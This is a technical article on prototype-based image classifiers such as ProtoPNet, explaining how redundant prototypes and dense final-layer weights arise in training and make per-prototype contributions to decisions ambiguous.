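# Redundant Prototypes and Dense Final Layers in Prototype Networks

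## How a prototype network reaches and explains a decision

A prototype network is an image classifier that decides by how well a picture matches a set of learned examples. Each example, called a prototype, is a vector of numbers that stands for a typical piece of an image, such as the barred wing of one species of woodpecker. The network measures how strongly each prototype is present in a new photograph, multiplies that measurement by a weight, and adds the products into one score per class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The same sum also explains the prediction, because it shows how much each prototype contributed. For example, the network may classify a bird as a red-bellied woodpecker because its head matches one prototype and its wing matches another.

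Ordinary neural networks provide no such account. People usually fit an explanation to the network after it has been trained. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* that several such explanations can contradict one another, all look convincing, and all be wrong. They instead built the comparison with prototypes into the network itself. Their model for handwritten digits had 15 prototypes, each representing a whole digit, and a decoder that turned every prototype back into a picture. It classified 99.22% of the test images correctly, against 99.23% for a conventional network of similar complexity. The 150 weights connecting the 15 prototypes to the ten digits fit in one printed table, which a reader could go through in a few minutes.

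Such decoders fail to produce realistic pictures from natural photographs. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) therefore dropped the decoder and let each prototype represent part of an image. Its network, ProtoPNet, presented at NeurIPS in 2019, is the standard example of a prototype network, and researchers still use it. Schlinge (2025) evaluated it alongside its successors ProtoPool and PIP-Net, and Moffett (2026) trained it to compare similarity measures.

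Prototype networks are usually tested on CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. TensorFlow's catalogue lists 5,994 images for training and 5,794 for testing, so each species has about 30 training photographs. The annotations include 15 part locations per image, but ProtoPNet learns its parts from the species labels alone, on photographs that Chen and colleagues cropped to the bird. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that some of its images also occur in ImageNet, the large collection used to pretrain ProtoPNet's convolutional layers. Published accuracies may therefore be slightly too high, both for prototype networks and for the conventional networks they are compared with.

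### From photograph to class score

A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels first passes through the convolutional layers of a standard network such as VGG-19 or ResNet-34. These layers slide learned filters across the image and record where each filter responds. Two more layers then produce the feature map, a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell, or patch, holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers between 0 and 1 that describes one region of the photograph. A prototype is a vector of the same length, so the network can compare it with each of the 49 patches.

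For every prototype and every patch the network computes the squared distance d², the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors. With 2,000 prototypes that makes 98,000 distances per photograph. It then turns each distance into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small positive constant ε keeps the formula finite when the distance is zero. Similarity falls as the distance grows. With a negligible ε and natural logarithms, a squared distance of 10 gives a similarity of about 0.1, a squared distance of 1 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.4. Below that, each tenfold drop in d² adds about 2.3, up to a maximum of log(1/ε), so near-identical matches score much higher than moderately close ones. Similarity never reaches zero, because the numerator always exceeds the denominator when ε is below 1. Even a prototype with no counterpart in the photograph therefore receives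 a small positive value.

Each prototype now has 49 similarities, one per location. The network keeps only the largest as the prototype's similarity score, written s(j) for prototype j. Because the score is a maximum, a wing counts wherever it appears in the image, and a second wing adds nothing to the score.

The last step is a table of weights, the final layer, with one weight w(k, j) for each pair of class k and prototype j. The score of a class, its logit, is the weighted sum

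logit(k) = w(k, 1) × s(1) + w(k, 2) × s(2) + … + w(k, m) × s(m)

where m is the number of prototypes. There is no constant term. A softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total over all classes, which yields probabilities that add up to 1. One term of the sum, w(k, j) × s(j), is the contribution of prototype j to class k. The contributions are what the network offers as its reasons.

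### The woodpecker's scoring sheet

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a test photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The per-decision explanation, also called a local explanation, lists prototypes with the image regions they matched and their contributions. The figure shows the following numbers for two candidate species.

| Class | Similarity score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
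| Red-bellied woodpecker, head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied woodpecker, wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied woodpecker, third prototype | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| **Red-bellied woodpecker, logit** | | | **32.736** |
| Red-cockaded woodpecker, first prototype | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded woodpecker, second prototype | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded woodpecker, third prototype | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
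| **Red-cockaded woodpecker, logit** | | | **16.886** |

Inverting the similarity formula shows how closely the patches match their prototypes. The head's score of 6.499 corresponds to a squared distance of at most 0.0015, and the wing's squared distance is about 0.0125. The correct species scores 15.85 points higher than the red-cockaded woodpecker, so the softmax gives it a probability more than seven million times as high.

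Alongside the numbers, the reader sees the region of the photograph that matched, the prototype, and the training photograph the prototype comes from. To draw a prototype, the software enlarges its 7 × 7 similarity map to the size of the training photograph, then draws the smallest rectangle containing the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity. The rectangle can mislead. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) show a case in which the strongest responses were on the background, but the rectangle around them included part of the object. In their own experiments, they outlined the strongly responding area instead.

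The three contributions listed for the red-bellied woodpecker add up to 16.929, which is 52% of its logit. Those listed for the red-cockaded woodpecker make up 41% of its logit. Chen and colleagues replace the remaining contributions with dots, so a reader of the figure can check each listed multiplication but not either total.

### How training sets the prototypes and the weights

Training runs in three stages, which Chen and colleagues may repeat in a cycle.

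In the first stage the convolutional layers and the prototypes learn together by stochastic gradient descent, that is, through many small corrections, each computed from a batch of training images. The final layer stays fixed. Every prototype belongs to one class from the start, and its weight is 1 for that class and −0.5 for each of the others. Suppose a head prototype of species A has a similarity score of 4 on a photograph of species B. It then adds 4 points to A and takes 2 from B, and the error that results pushes the prototype away from features that both species share. The quantity to minimise is

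cross-entropy + λ₁ × Clst + λ₂ × Sep

in which λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative importance of the terms. Cross-entropy is the standard cost of a wrong or hesitant classification: the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, averaged over the training images. The other two terms shape the space in which the network measures distance. For n training images, with image i belonging to class y(i) and z running over the patches of that image,

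Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ min over prototypes j of class y(i), min over z, of ‖z − p(j)‖²

Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ min over prototypes j of all other classes, min over z, of ‖z − p(j)‖²

The cluster cost Clst is small when each image has a patch close to at least one prototype of its own class, wherever the other prototypes lie. The separation cost Sep has a minus sign, so minimising it pushes the patches of an image away from the nearest prototype of any other class. Li and colleagues had already used a cost similar to Clst, which pulled every training image towards some prototype. When they removed it in an experiment with pictures of cars, some of the prototypes looked alike.

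The second stage is projection. Up to this point a prototype is an arbitrary vector that nobody can look at. Projection replaces it with the nearest patch from the training images of its own class:

p(j) ← the patch z, among all training patches of the class, that minimises ‖z − p(j)‖

With about 30 photographs per species and 49 patches in each, a bird prototype has about 1,470 candidate patches. Once the prototype is replaced by the encoding of one of them, the software can display that patch without a decoder.

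Moving the prototypes could change the predictions, but Chen and colleagues prove that the effect on the logits is limited if each prototype moves only a little relative to its distance from the image and some further conditions hold. The logit of the correct class then falls by at most m′ log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), and no other logit rises by more than that. Here m′ is the number of prototypes per class, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that governs how far the prototypes may move. With ten prototypes per class, the bound lies between 6.9 and 8.1 for every permitted δ, so the theorem guarantees an unchanged prediction only for images whose two highest logits are at least about 14 apart. It also assumes weights of 0 between a prototype and the other classes, whereas the first stage uses −0.5.

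The third stage freezes everything except the final layer and adjusts the weights to minimise

cross-entropy + λ Σₖ Σ |w(k, j)|, the inner sum running over the prototypes j that do not belong to class k

The second part is an L1 penalty, which pushes the weights towards zero by adding a cost proportional to the sum of their absolute values. With the rest of the network frozen, the problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The penalty covers only the weights between a prototype and the classes to which it does not belong. Chen and colleagues want those weights near zero so that the network relies less on arguments by elimination, such as concluding that a bird belongs to one species because it contains a patch untypical of another. A prototype's weight for its own class starts at 1 and carries no penalty, so only the cross-entropy determines how it changes, which is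 why the weight beside the woodpecker's head is 1.180.

### How much of the sum a reader sees

Chen and colleagues gave each of the 200 species ten prototypes, for a total of 2,000 before pruning. The final layer therefore has 200 × 2,000 = 400,000 weights. Only 2,000 of these connect a prototype to its own class, and the L1 penalty is meant to shrink the other 398,000.

Single networks of this design correctly classified between 76.1% and 80.2% of the cropped test photographs, at worst 3.5 percentage points below the same convolutional network without prototypes. Chen and colleagues reached 84.8% by adding the logits of three networks. They point out that the sum of several scoring sheets is still a scoring sheet, but with ten prototypes per species in each network, the combined sheet has 30 per species and 6,000 in all.

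The argument for such explanations is that the contributions add up exactly to the class score and the network uses these same numbers to decide, whereas an explanation fitted afterwards may describe a different computation. The exact sum does not show whether two patches that are close together in the network's space also look alike to a person, which Davoodi and colleagues test separately. The sum is also exact only when every contribution is included. A reader needs all 2,000 contributions to confirm the woodpecker's 32.736 points, and the other species' lists to see why they scored lower.

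Readers usually see only the few strongest terms in such a list, as in the woodpecker figure. Davoodi and colleagues say that a person cannot be expected to look at 2,000 prototypes and their activations to understand a single classification. In a published review of the 2019 NeurIPS paper, one reviewer had doubts about a far smaller number, remarking that people probably look at fewer than ten regions when they identify something.

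Explanation size is the number of prototypes a reader must inspect. Local size counts the prototypes behind a single decision, and global size counts those in the entire model, following the distinction that Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) draw in *PIP-Net* between local and global explanations. Kumar (2025) puts both sizes at 2,000 for ProtoPNet on the bird photographs. In the same comparison, one version of PIP-Net, a later prototype network whose training drives most final-layer weights to zero, has a global size of 495 and a local size of 10.

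Two conditions make a long list even harder to use. One is redundancy, where two or more prototypes respond to the same feature, so that one adds little or no information to the other. The original paper may contain an example: the three prototypes nearest to a photograph of a Florida jay all show wings, and the three nearest to a cardinal all show heads. Chen and colleagues correctly present these as evidence that prototypes match the right body part. The three wing prototypes may well record different things about a wing, but the figure doesn't show whether they do.

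The other condition is a dense final layer, in which most weights are nonzero, whereas most weights in a sparse layer are exactly zero. Similarity scores are never zero either, so in a fully dense layer all 2,000 scores contribute to each of the 200 logits, making 400,000 contributions for every bird photograph.

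## Why training produces duplicate prototypes and dense weights

ProtoPNet's training objective has no term that measures whether two prototypes of the same class differ, and redundancy within a class starts from that omission. The final layer stays dense for a similar reason, because the L1 penalty skips some weights and brings the others only close to zero. Readers can check these points in the formulas, but far fewer experiments isolate a single term, and some published explanations remain conjectures.

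### What the cluster cost leaves out

The cluster cost counts only the closest match between each photograph and the prototypes of its class. If a species has two prototypes whose best-matching patches in a photograph lie at squared distances of 0.1 and 3, the photograph adds 0.1 to the sum. It still adds 0.1 if the second prototype becomes a copy of the first, so the cluster cost doesn't penalize duplicates or reward learning a second feature.

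The minimum also means that a gradient step on this cost pulls only the closest of the ten prototypes towards its patch. Different photographs can have different closest prototypes, so in a varied class the cost may well spread several of them out, as a clustering algorithm would. But if a patch looks much the same in all 30 photographs, one prototype can keep the cost low for the whole species.

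The separation cost doesn't keep prototypes of the same class apart, since it compares patches only with the prototypes of other classes. Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, list clustering and separation losses among the terms that existing networks use against collapse, the convergence of prototypes on identical features, but the formulas don't support this for prototypes of the same class. *Improving Prototypical Parts Abstraction for Case-Based Reasoning Explanations* (2024), on recognising types of kidney stone, reviews the same terms and warns that variety can be lost without a further term against collapse. *Enhanced Prototypical Part Network (EPPNet) For Explainable Image Classification Via Prototypes* (2024) replaces the smallest distance with the mean of several. That can pull more prototypes towards the image, but the formula still contains no distance between two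 prototypes.

A stronger claim is that the cluster cost itself makes repetition likely. *Enhancing Interpretability of Vertebrae Fracture Grading using Human-interpretable Prototypes* (2024) makes this claim for images of the spine, where similar shapes and textures recur in different places. In its experiments, penalizing the cosine similarity between prototypes of the same class markedly reduced redundancy. This supports the view that the lack of such a penalty is a cause of redundancy, but showing that the cluster cost draws prototypes together would require training the same network with and without that cost. *ProtoSeg* (2023), a prototype network that labels every pixel, dropped both the cluster and separation costs, but it also added a diversity term for prototypes of the same class, so its design does not isolate the effect of either change.

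### Ten prototypes with the same reward

Cross-entropy affects every prototype of a class, and in the first training stage it affects them all in the same way, because the weights stay fixed at 1 and −0.5. Differentiating the cross-entropy of one photograph with respect to a similarity score s(j) gives

−1.5 × (1 − P(c)) if prototype j belongs to the correct class c

1.5 × P(k) if prototype j belongs to another class k

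where P is the probability that the network assigns to the class. If the network gives the correct species a probability of 0.6, the slope is −0.6 for all ten of its prototypes. A small increase in any of the ten scores lowers the cost equally. On a photograph of a similar species, the slope is positive for the same ten prototypes, and again equal.

The best patch for all ten prototypes is therefore one that appears in every photograph of their species and in no photograph of similar-looking species. If the head is the most distinctive part, it is the best match for all ten. A copy of the head prototype adds as much to the logit as the original, because both have a weight of 1.

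The training formulas favour duplicate prototypes but do not make them unavoidable, for two reasons. First, the similarity score uses only the best-matching patch, so a prototype moves towards whatever it already resembles most. The pull weakens quickly with distance and, by the similarity formula, is 100 times as strong at a squared distance of 0.1 as at 10. A prototype that starts near a tail patch may therefore stay with tails. Second, cross-entropy produces the largest gradients for photographs that the network gets wrong. If the head is hidden in some of them, a tail prototype can reduce the loss more than another head prototype would.

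Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *This Looks Distinctly Like That* that duplicate prototypes are unavoidable. They base this on neural collapse, the tendency of a class's features to converge on the class average late in training. If every patch of a species approaches one vector, every prototype that matches those patches approaches it too. This derivation describes the limit of endless training and assumes that the collapse reaches each individual patch. In that limit, head, wing and background would all have the same vector, and a similarity map would have no peak. The ProtoPNet figures show peaks on heads and wings, so these networks stop well short of the limit.

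The accompanying experiment also does not directly test the predicted collapse of prototypes to a single vector. Jia and colleagues force the prototypes of a class to be perpendicular to one another. Without that constraint, accuracy on the bird photographs fell from 88.4% to 85.2%, and consistency, which measures whether a prototype matches the same body part across images, fell from 76.8 to 65.0. The constraint helps their network, but neither number measures how close the prototypes came to one another.

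*Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025) studies self-supervised learning, in which networks learn from unlabelled images. It attributes prototype collapse to training the image encoder and the prototypes jointly under one loss, and reports that a separate objective for the prototypes keeps them diverse. ProtoPNet also trains both together, but its loss uses class labels. The result is therefore a reason to try separate objectives in ProtoPNet, although it does not establish that joint training causes ProtoPNet's duplicate prototypes.

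### How projection makes exact copies

Projection can make two prototypes identical in one step, because it moves each prototype to its nearest patch even if another prototype has already moved there. Gradient steps alone would hardly ever make two vectors of 128 numbers exactly equal. For example, two prototypes, shortened here to two numbers each, might be at (0.30, 0.70) and (0.36, 0.66). If the patch at (0.33, 0.69) is the nearest to both, projection moves both to (0.33, 0.69). From then on, they have the same similarity score on every photograph.

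Two prototypes that share a nearest patch were usually already close together. But the cluster cost only pulls the closest prototype, so some prototypes that are never the closest may end the first stage far from any patch. Two of these can be far from each other and still share a nearest patch.

Further training does little to separate the copies. Because their scores are equal, cross-entropy gives them identical gradients as long as their weights are also equal. Only implementation details, such as how the software breaks ties in the cluster cost, can then move them apart.

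Observations of trained networks confirm this mechanism more strongly than the others in this section. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) trained ProtoPNet on the bird photographs and found pairs of prototypes in the same class with a distance of exactly zero between them. *ProtoSeg* includes a step that deletes prototypes projected onto the same patch.

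### One feature stored for several species

Duplication between classes has a different cause. Two species of sparrow may have similar eyes, but a match to the first one's eye prototype lowers the second one's score. The second species therefore needs its own eye prototype to gain points from the same feature. The separation cost and the negative weights then push each species' patches away from the other's prototype, so the two eyes end up in different parts of the latent space.

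Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020) describe this effect in *ProtoPShare* and illustrate it with the eyes of Henslow's and Lincoln's sparrows. They also show two prototypes for a bright belly with greyish wings that look alike to a person but lie far apart in the network's space. These examples show that such pairs occur, but the researchers did not train the network without the separation cost to see whether the pairs would then move closer together.

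Two distant prototypes cannot both match one patch closely. If they are 1 unit apart and a patch lies 0.1 from the first, the patch must be at least 0.9 from the second. Its similarity is then about 4.6 to the first and at most 0.8 to the second. A viewer sees the same belly in both prototypes, even though the network scores the patch very differently against each. A search for duplicates that compares only the vectors will miss these pairs.

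The same pressure may add to the crowding of prototypes within a class. Training penalizes prototypes for matching features shared with other species, so the ten prototypes of each species have fewer features to match.

### Weights that approach zero without reaching it

The L1 penalty omits the weights between prototypes and their own classes. Cross-entropy doesn't favour a weight of exactly zero over one close to zero, so each species normally keeps all ten of its own contributions, including those from duplicate prototypes. These weights make up only 0.5% of the final layer's weights, so the layer's overall density depends on the other 99.5%.

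Chen and colleagues aim for w ≈ 0, not w = 0, for the weights between a species and other species' prototypes. A reader can leave out a prototype whose weight is exactly zero, but one with a weight of 0.001 still contributes to the logit. Each species has 1,990 such weights. If all were 0.001 and all the scores were 1, they would add about 2 points to the logit, nearly as much as the third prototype in the red-cockaded woodpecker's list. Weights of opposite sign would partly cancel, but a reader would have to add up the contributions to know that.

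The penalised cost does have its minimum at exact zeros. A weight belongs at zero whenever the slope of the cross-entropy there is smaller in size than λ, the strength of the penalty. The difficulty lies in getting there. Take a weight of 0.005, a step size of 0.1, λ = 0.05, and a cross-entropy slope of 0.01 that stays constant. An ordinary gradient step subtracts the step size times the sum of both slopes:

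0.005 − 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.05) = −0.001

The weight has crossed zero, so the penalty now pushes it in the opposite direction. The following steps give 0.003, −0.003, 0.001 and −0.005, then −0.001 again. Smaller steps narrow this range, but the weight lands exactly on zero only by coincidence.

A proximal step, also called soft thresholding, treats the two parts separately. It first follows the cross-entropy alone:

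0.005 − 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.004

It then moves the result towards zero by the step size times λ, here 0.005, and stops at zero if the result would cross it. Since 0.004 is less than 0.005, the new weight is exactly 0. The next step takes the weight to −0.001 and then back to 0, where it stays.

Jia and colleagues use a version of this step for non-negative weights because ordinary stochastic gradient descent leaves small residual values. They apply it to a different set of weights and do not compare it with ordinary stochastic gradient descent on ProtoPNet's final layer, so the explanation for that layer relies on the arithmetic.

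### More slots than distinctive parts

ProtoPNet's designers choose the number of prototypes per class before training. If a species has four distinctive parts and ten prototypes, at least six must repeat a part or match something less useful, such as the background. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) found both outcomes in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*. Five of the ten western grebe prototypes show the neck. Of the red-breasted merganser's prototypes, two show the neck and two show the background. The researchers suspected that the preset number was too high, but did not test other numbers.

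Jia and colleagues also argue that giving every class the same number of prototypes causes redundancy. Their network starts with ten prototypes per class and removes some during training, after which most bird photographs activate three. That number also depends on how strongly training penalises additional prototypes and overlap between them, so it does not show that a bird has three distinctive parts.

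Prototypes of the same species overlapped less in a direct comparison when each species had more of them, which complicates the explanation. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained ProtoPNet with three and with five prototypes per species. They drew a box around each prototype's strongest response and measured how much the boxes of a species overlapped. With one feature extractor, the average overlap was about 94% for three prototypes and 88% for five, and it also fell with the two other extractors they tried.

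Three prototypes overlapped more than five did (94% versus 88%), the opposite of what we would expect if surplus slots were the main cause. The missing incentive to differ explains the overlap better than a shortage of parts, since a bird surely has three parts worth telling apart. Five prototypes at 88% overlap still give a reader more repeated entries than three at 94%. Zhu and colleagues used vision transformers instead of the original convolutional layers, and with these ProtoPNet often responded to the background, so the figures may not carry over to the original design.

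### What spare prototypes can contribute

Reducing the number of prototypes from the start can lower accuracy. Rymarczyk and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 version with 2,000 prototypes and merged them step by step into 400, reaching 74.72% on the bird photographs. A ProtoPNet trained with 400 from the start, two per species, reached 72.59%. The merged network also had the advantage that several species could use the same prototype. Sharing alone does not explain the gain, because a third network that shared 400 prototypes among all species from the start reached 68.33%. That network was trained with cross-entropy alone, which may account for some of its deficit.

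Zhu and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with three and five prototypes per species, using three feature extractors. The extra prototypes raised accuracy from 75.94% to 78.91% with one extractor and from 84.90% to 85.52% with another, but lowered it from 88.47% to 88.16% with the third.

Extra prototypes may help by covering variation within a species, such as folded and spread wings, or white feathers in shade and in sunlight. Prototypes that show the same part can also respond to different properties of it. Nauta and colleagues tested this by altering the colour, contrast, shape or texture of photographs and recording how much each similarity score fell. Four white pelican prototypes looked very similar, but on one test photograph, one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue, and one on texture. Among pairs of prototypes that lay close together in the network's space, a few clearly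 depended on different properties, but most depended on much the same ones and are probably duplicates.

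## Why contributions become ambiguous when prototypes overlap

Prototype networks present each contribution, a weight multiplied by a similarity score, as one reason for the decision. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) defines a prototype's relevance to a decision as this product, and *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) describes a logit as a sum of similarity scores weighted by their importance to the class. This interpretation is reasonable when each prototype responds to a different feature. When two prototypes respond to the same feature, many pairs of weights give the same logit, so each prototype's contribution depends on which pair training happens to reach.

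### Two copies of one prototype

As an illustration, suppose that projection has moved two wing prototypes of one species to the same patch, and that both have a similarity score of 4.0 on a photograph. Three different pairs of weights give the species 8.0 points:

| Weights | Contributions | Sum | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 4.0 and 4.0 | 8.0 | 2 | 2 |
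| 2 and 0 | 8.0 and 0 | 8.0 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 and −3 | 20.0 and −12.0 | 8.0 | 8 | 34 |

The copies also have equal scores on every other photograph, so any two weights that add up to 2 produce the same predictions. More data cannot show which pair is right. Yet a reader would conclude from the first row that the prototypes matter equally, from the second that one of them is useless, and from the third that one counts against the species.

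Ordinary linear regression has the same problem. Tibshirani points out that when there are more variables than observations, at least one variable always has a positive weight in one best-fitting solution and a negative weight in another (*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, 2012).

Adding a penalty narrows the choice of weights. An L1 penalty is the same for the first two rows and four times as large for the third. It therefore rules out opposite signs but still allows every split between (2, 0) and (0, 2). Tibshirani proves more generally that in L1-penalised regression, all solutions give the same fitted values and the same sum of absolute weights, and no two give a variable opposite signs. They may still use different variables. In his example with ten variables and five observations, one algorithm gave the fourth variable a weight of 0.497 and another gave it 0.

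A squared penalty is lowest when the two weights are equal, so it selects (1, 1). *A Component Lasso* (2013) cites a proof by Zou and Hastie that identical predictors also receive equal weights under the elastic net, which combines the squared and L1 penalties. The even split is a convention, though, because the shape of the penalty produces it for any two copies. A squared penalty alone also leaves many small weights, which the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) warns can be difficult to interpret.

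ProtoPNet has no penalty on the weights between a prototype and its own class, so its training cost is the same for all three rows. The starting weights determine the split. For one photograph, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to a final-layer weight is

(P(k) − y(k)) × s(j)

where y(k) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Two copies have the same s(j) and therefore the same slope, whatever their weights are. Since both start at 1, each gradient step moves them by the same amount and they stay equal. Had they started at 2 and 0, they would have kept that difference of 2, with identical predictions. The equal credit that a reader sees is left over from the initialisation.

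### Two prototypes that almost agree

Suppose the two wing prototypes score 4.00 and 4.05. Weights of 2 and 0 add 8.00 to the logit, and weights of 5 and −3 add 20.00 − 12.15 = 7.85. The logit changes by only 0.15, but the first prototype's contribution goes from 8.00 to 20.00 and the second's from 0 to −12.15.

An L1 penalty on these weights would now select one solution. Reaching 8 points takes a weight of 2.000 on the first prototype but only 1.975 on the second, so the second, which scores 0.05 higher, gets all the credit. Tibshirani shows that L1-penalised regression has a single solution with probability one if the predictors come from a continuous distribution. That result does not cover the exact copies that projection creates. For near-copies, the solution can be unique but still depend on a tiny difference in scores.

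Statisticians describe the resulting instability with the variance inflation factor. In a linear regression with two predictors whose correlation is ρ, the variance of each weight is

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times what it would be without the correlation. The variance here measures how much the weight would change if someone collected new data of the same kind and fitted the model again. A correlation of 0.9 gives a factor of 5.3, 0.99 gives 50, and 0.999 gives 500. The typical error of a weight grows with the square root, so at 0.99 it is about seven times as large. With more predictors, R² replaces ρ²: the share of one predictor's variation that all the others together account for. A prototype can therefore be redundant even if no single other prototype resembles it. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) reports a factor of around 10,000 for one feature in a dataset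 on superconductors, which makes the typical error a hundred times larger.

These factors only partly apply to a softmax classifier, where each photograph counts in proportion to P(k) × (1 − P(k)) for class k. A photograph with P(k) = 99.9% counts about 1/250 as much as one with P(k) = 50%, so the correlation between scores matters mainly on photographs the network is uncertain about.

ProtoPNet's final layer also has no constant term, so a different version of the factor is needed. *Centered and non-centered variance inflation factor* (2019) defines a version that uses the predictors' raw values instead of their deviations from the mean. Because similarity scores are always positive, this non-centred factor is large even for unrelated prototypes. Two uncorrelated scores with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 have an ordinary factor of 1 and a non-centred factor of 8.8. The non-centred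 factor uses orthogonal predictors as its baseline, and positive scores can never be orthogonal, so the 8.8 is not evidence of redundancy.

Both versions assume that training has reached an optimal set of weights, but ProtoPNet may not have one. If the own-class scores alone rank the correct species first on every training photograph, raising all the own-class weights together keeps lowering the cross-entropy towards zero, and no penalty limits their growth. The final weights then depend on when training ends.

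ProtoPNet's fixed starting weights limit this ambiguity. In the example with scores of 4.00 and 4.05, the slope for raising both weights together is proportional to 8.05, while the slope for raising one and lowering the other is proportional to 0.05. Training that starts from (1, 1) therefore changes the sum of the weights much faster than their difference. The six weights printed in the woodpecker figure are consistent with this. They range from 1.046 to 1.180, much closer together than 5 and −3, so near-copies in ProtoPNet probably share credit about evenly.

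Random starting weights are riskier, as experiments with other additive models show. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) trained neural additive models, which learn one curve per input and add up the results. They fitted the models to Californian house prices from 60 random starting points. An input's importance varied more between runs when it was strongly correlated with another input, as longitude is with latitude. The contributions of population and number of households largely cancelled each other out.

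When Siems and colleagues penalised correlation between the terms, the cancelling contributions shrank and the importances became more consistent, but the average test error rose by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64. Each run tended to keep one input of a correlated pair and drop the other, so the importances for these pairs fell into two clusters. Zhang, Martinelli and John (*Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, 2025) object that this choice is arbitrary when the two inputs are identical. They argue that even a method that always returns the same model may give only one of several valid accounts of the data.

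### How a repeated feature slips down the list

Even when weights are stable and equal, they can mislead a reader about which part of the bird counts most. In another example, a head prototype contributes 5.0 points and two copies of a wing prototype contribute 4.0 each, all with a weight of 1. A list sorted by contribution starts with the head, although the wing contributes 8.0 points in total. If training spread those 8.0 points over four copies, each would contribute only 2.0 and fall further below the head.

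Which part matters more depends on what one changes. The table shows how far the logit falls in each case, assuming a covered part's score drops to 0.5 because the prototype then finds a weak match elsewhere.

| Change | Wing | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one prototype and keep the other weights | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Delete one prototype and refit the final layer | 0 | up to 5.0, depending on the remaining prototypes |
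| Cover the part in the photograph | 7.0 | 4.5 |

Deleting one prototype without refitting gives the same order as the list. After refitting, the remaining wing prototype has a weight of 2, and the deleted one was not needed. Covering the wing lowers both wing scores at once and ranks the wing above the head. A reader who sees a picture of a wing beside a number probably wants to know how much the wing matters, and covering the wing comes closest to measuring that.

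A direct cause can look dispensable when a model is refitted without it. Zhang, Martinelli and John fitted additive models to artificial data in which the outcome depends directly on three variables, one of which is almost exactly the square of a fourth. When they replaced that variable with the fourth and refitted, the test error rose from 0.528 to 0.539, about as much as it varies between training runs.

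According to *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, every cell of the feature map depends on the whole photograph in most of the architectures earlier prototype networks used, and even in VGG-19 a cell depends on 70% of it on average. Covering the wing in a photograph can therefore also change the head's score, in which case the measured fall would combine the loss of the wing with effects on other prototypes.

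Shapley values do not correct the ranking. A prototype's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders of adding the prototypes to the model. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype networks, lists a method that computes these values in place of similarities. Suppose we refit the example after each addition. Whichever wing copy comes first adds 8.0 points and the other adds nothing, so each averages 4.0 and the head still ranks first with 5.0.

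### Adding the same amount for every class

The softmax creates a second ambiguity, which doesn't require any duplicates. Suppose that someone adds an amount g to prototype j's weight for every class. Every logit then rises by the same c = g × s(j), and the probability of class k becomes

e^(logit(k) + c) / Σᵢ e^(logit(i) + c) = e^logit(k) / Σᵢ e^logit(i)

because the factor e^c cancels. The amount can be different for each prototype, so a network with 2,000 prototypes has 2,000 numbers that anyone can change without affecting a single probability.

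Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, prove this for all additive models that end in a softmax. They draw six versions of a model with three classes and one input, all of which make identical predictions. The three curves all rise in one version, all fall in another, and oscillate in a third.

ProtoPNet's starting weights of 1 and −0.5 are an example. They give a species the logit

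logit(k) = Σ own scores − 0.5 × Σ other scores = 1.5 × Σ own scores − 0.5 × Σ all scores

The last term is the same for every species, so the softmax cancels it. Weights of 1 and −0.5 therefore give exactly the same predictions as weights of 1.5 and 0, but a species' list of contributions has 1,990 negative terms with the first pair and none with the second.

The two lists can leave opposite impressions even though the probability is the same. If a species' own prototypes each score 4.0 and all the others each score 0.1, the first list adds up to 40 − 99.5 = −59.5, which looks like a strong case against the species, while the second adds up to 60, which looks like a strong case for it.

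This equivalence also extends the projection theorem of Chen and colleagues, which assumes weights of 1 and 0, to the starting weights. These weights make the gaps between logits 1.5 times as large. The gap between the two highest logits that guarantees an unchanged prediction grows by the same factor, from about 14 to about 21.

ProtoPNet's L1 penalty distinguishes between the two lists of weights. The starting weights have a penalty of 398,000 × 0.5 = 199,000 times λ, while weights of 1.5 and 0 have none. At an exact minimum, the median of a prototype's 199 weights for other classes must be zero. Otherwise, shifting all of the prototype's weights by the same amount could lower the penalty without changing any prediction. A full optimisation would therefore remove this ambiguity, but it would not determine how weight is split between duplicate prototypes of the same class.

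Comparing two classes removes it for any weights. For classes a and b,

logit(a) − logit(b) = Σⱼ [w(a, j) − w(b, j)] × s(j)

Adding the same amount to both w(a, j) and w(b, j) leaves every term of this contrast unchanged, because the amount cancels inside the brackets. Raising e to the power of the contrast gives the ratio of species a's probability to species b's. With the starting weights, the ten prototypes of a contribute 1.5 times their scores, the ten of b contribute −1.5 times theirs, and the other 1,980 contribute nothing. These 20 terms therefore determine the ratio, even though all 400,000 weights are non-zero.

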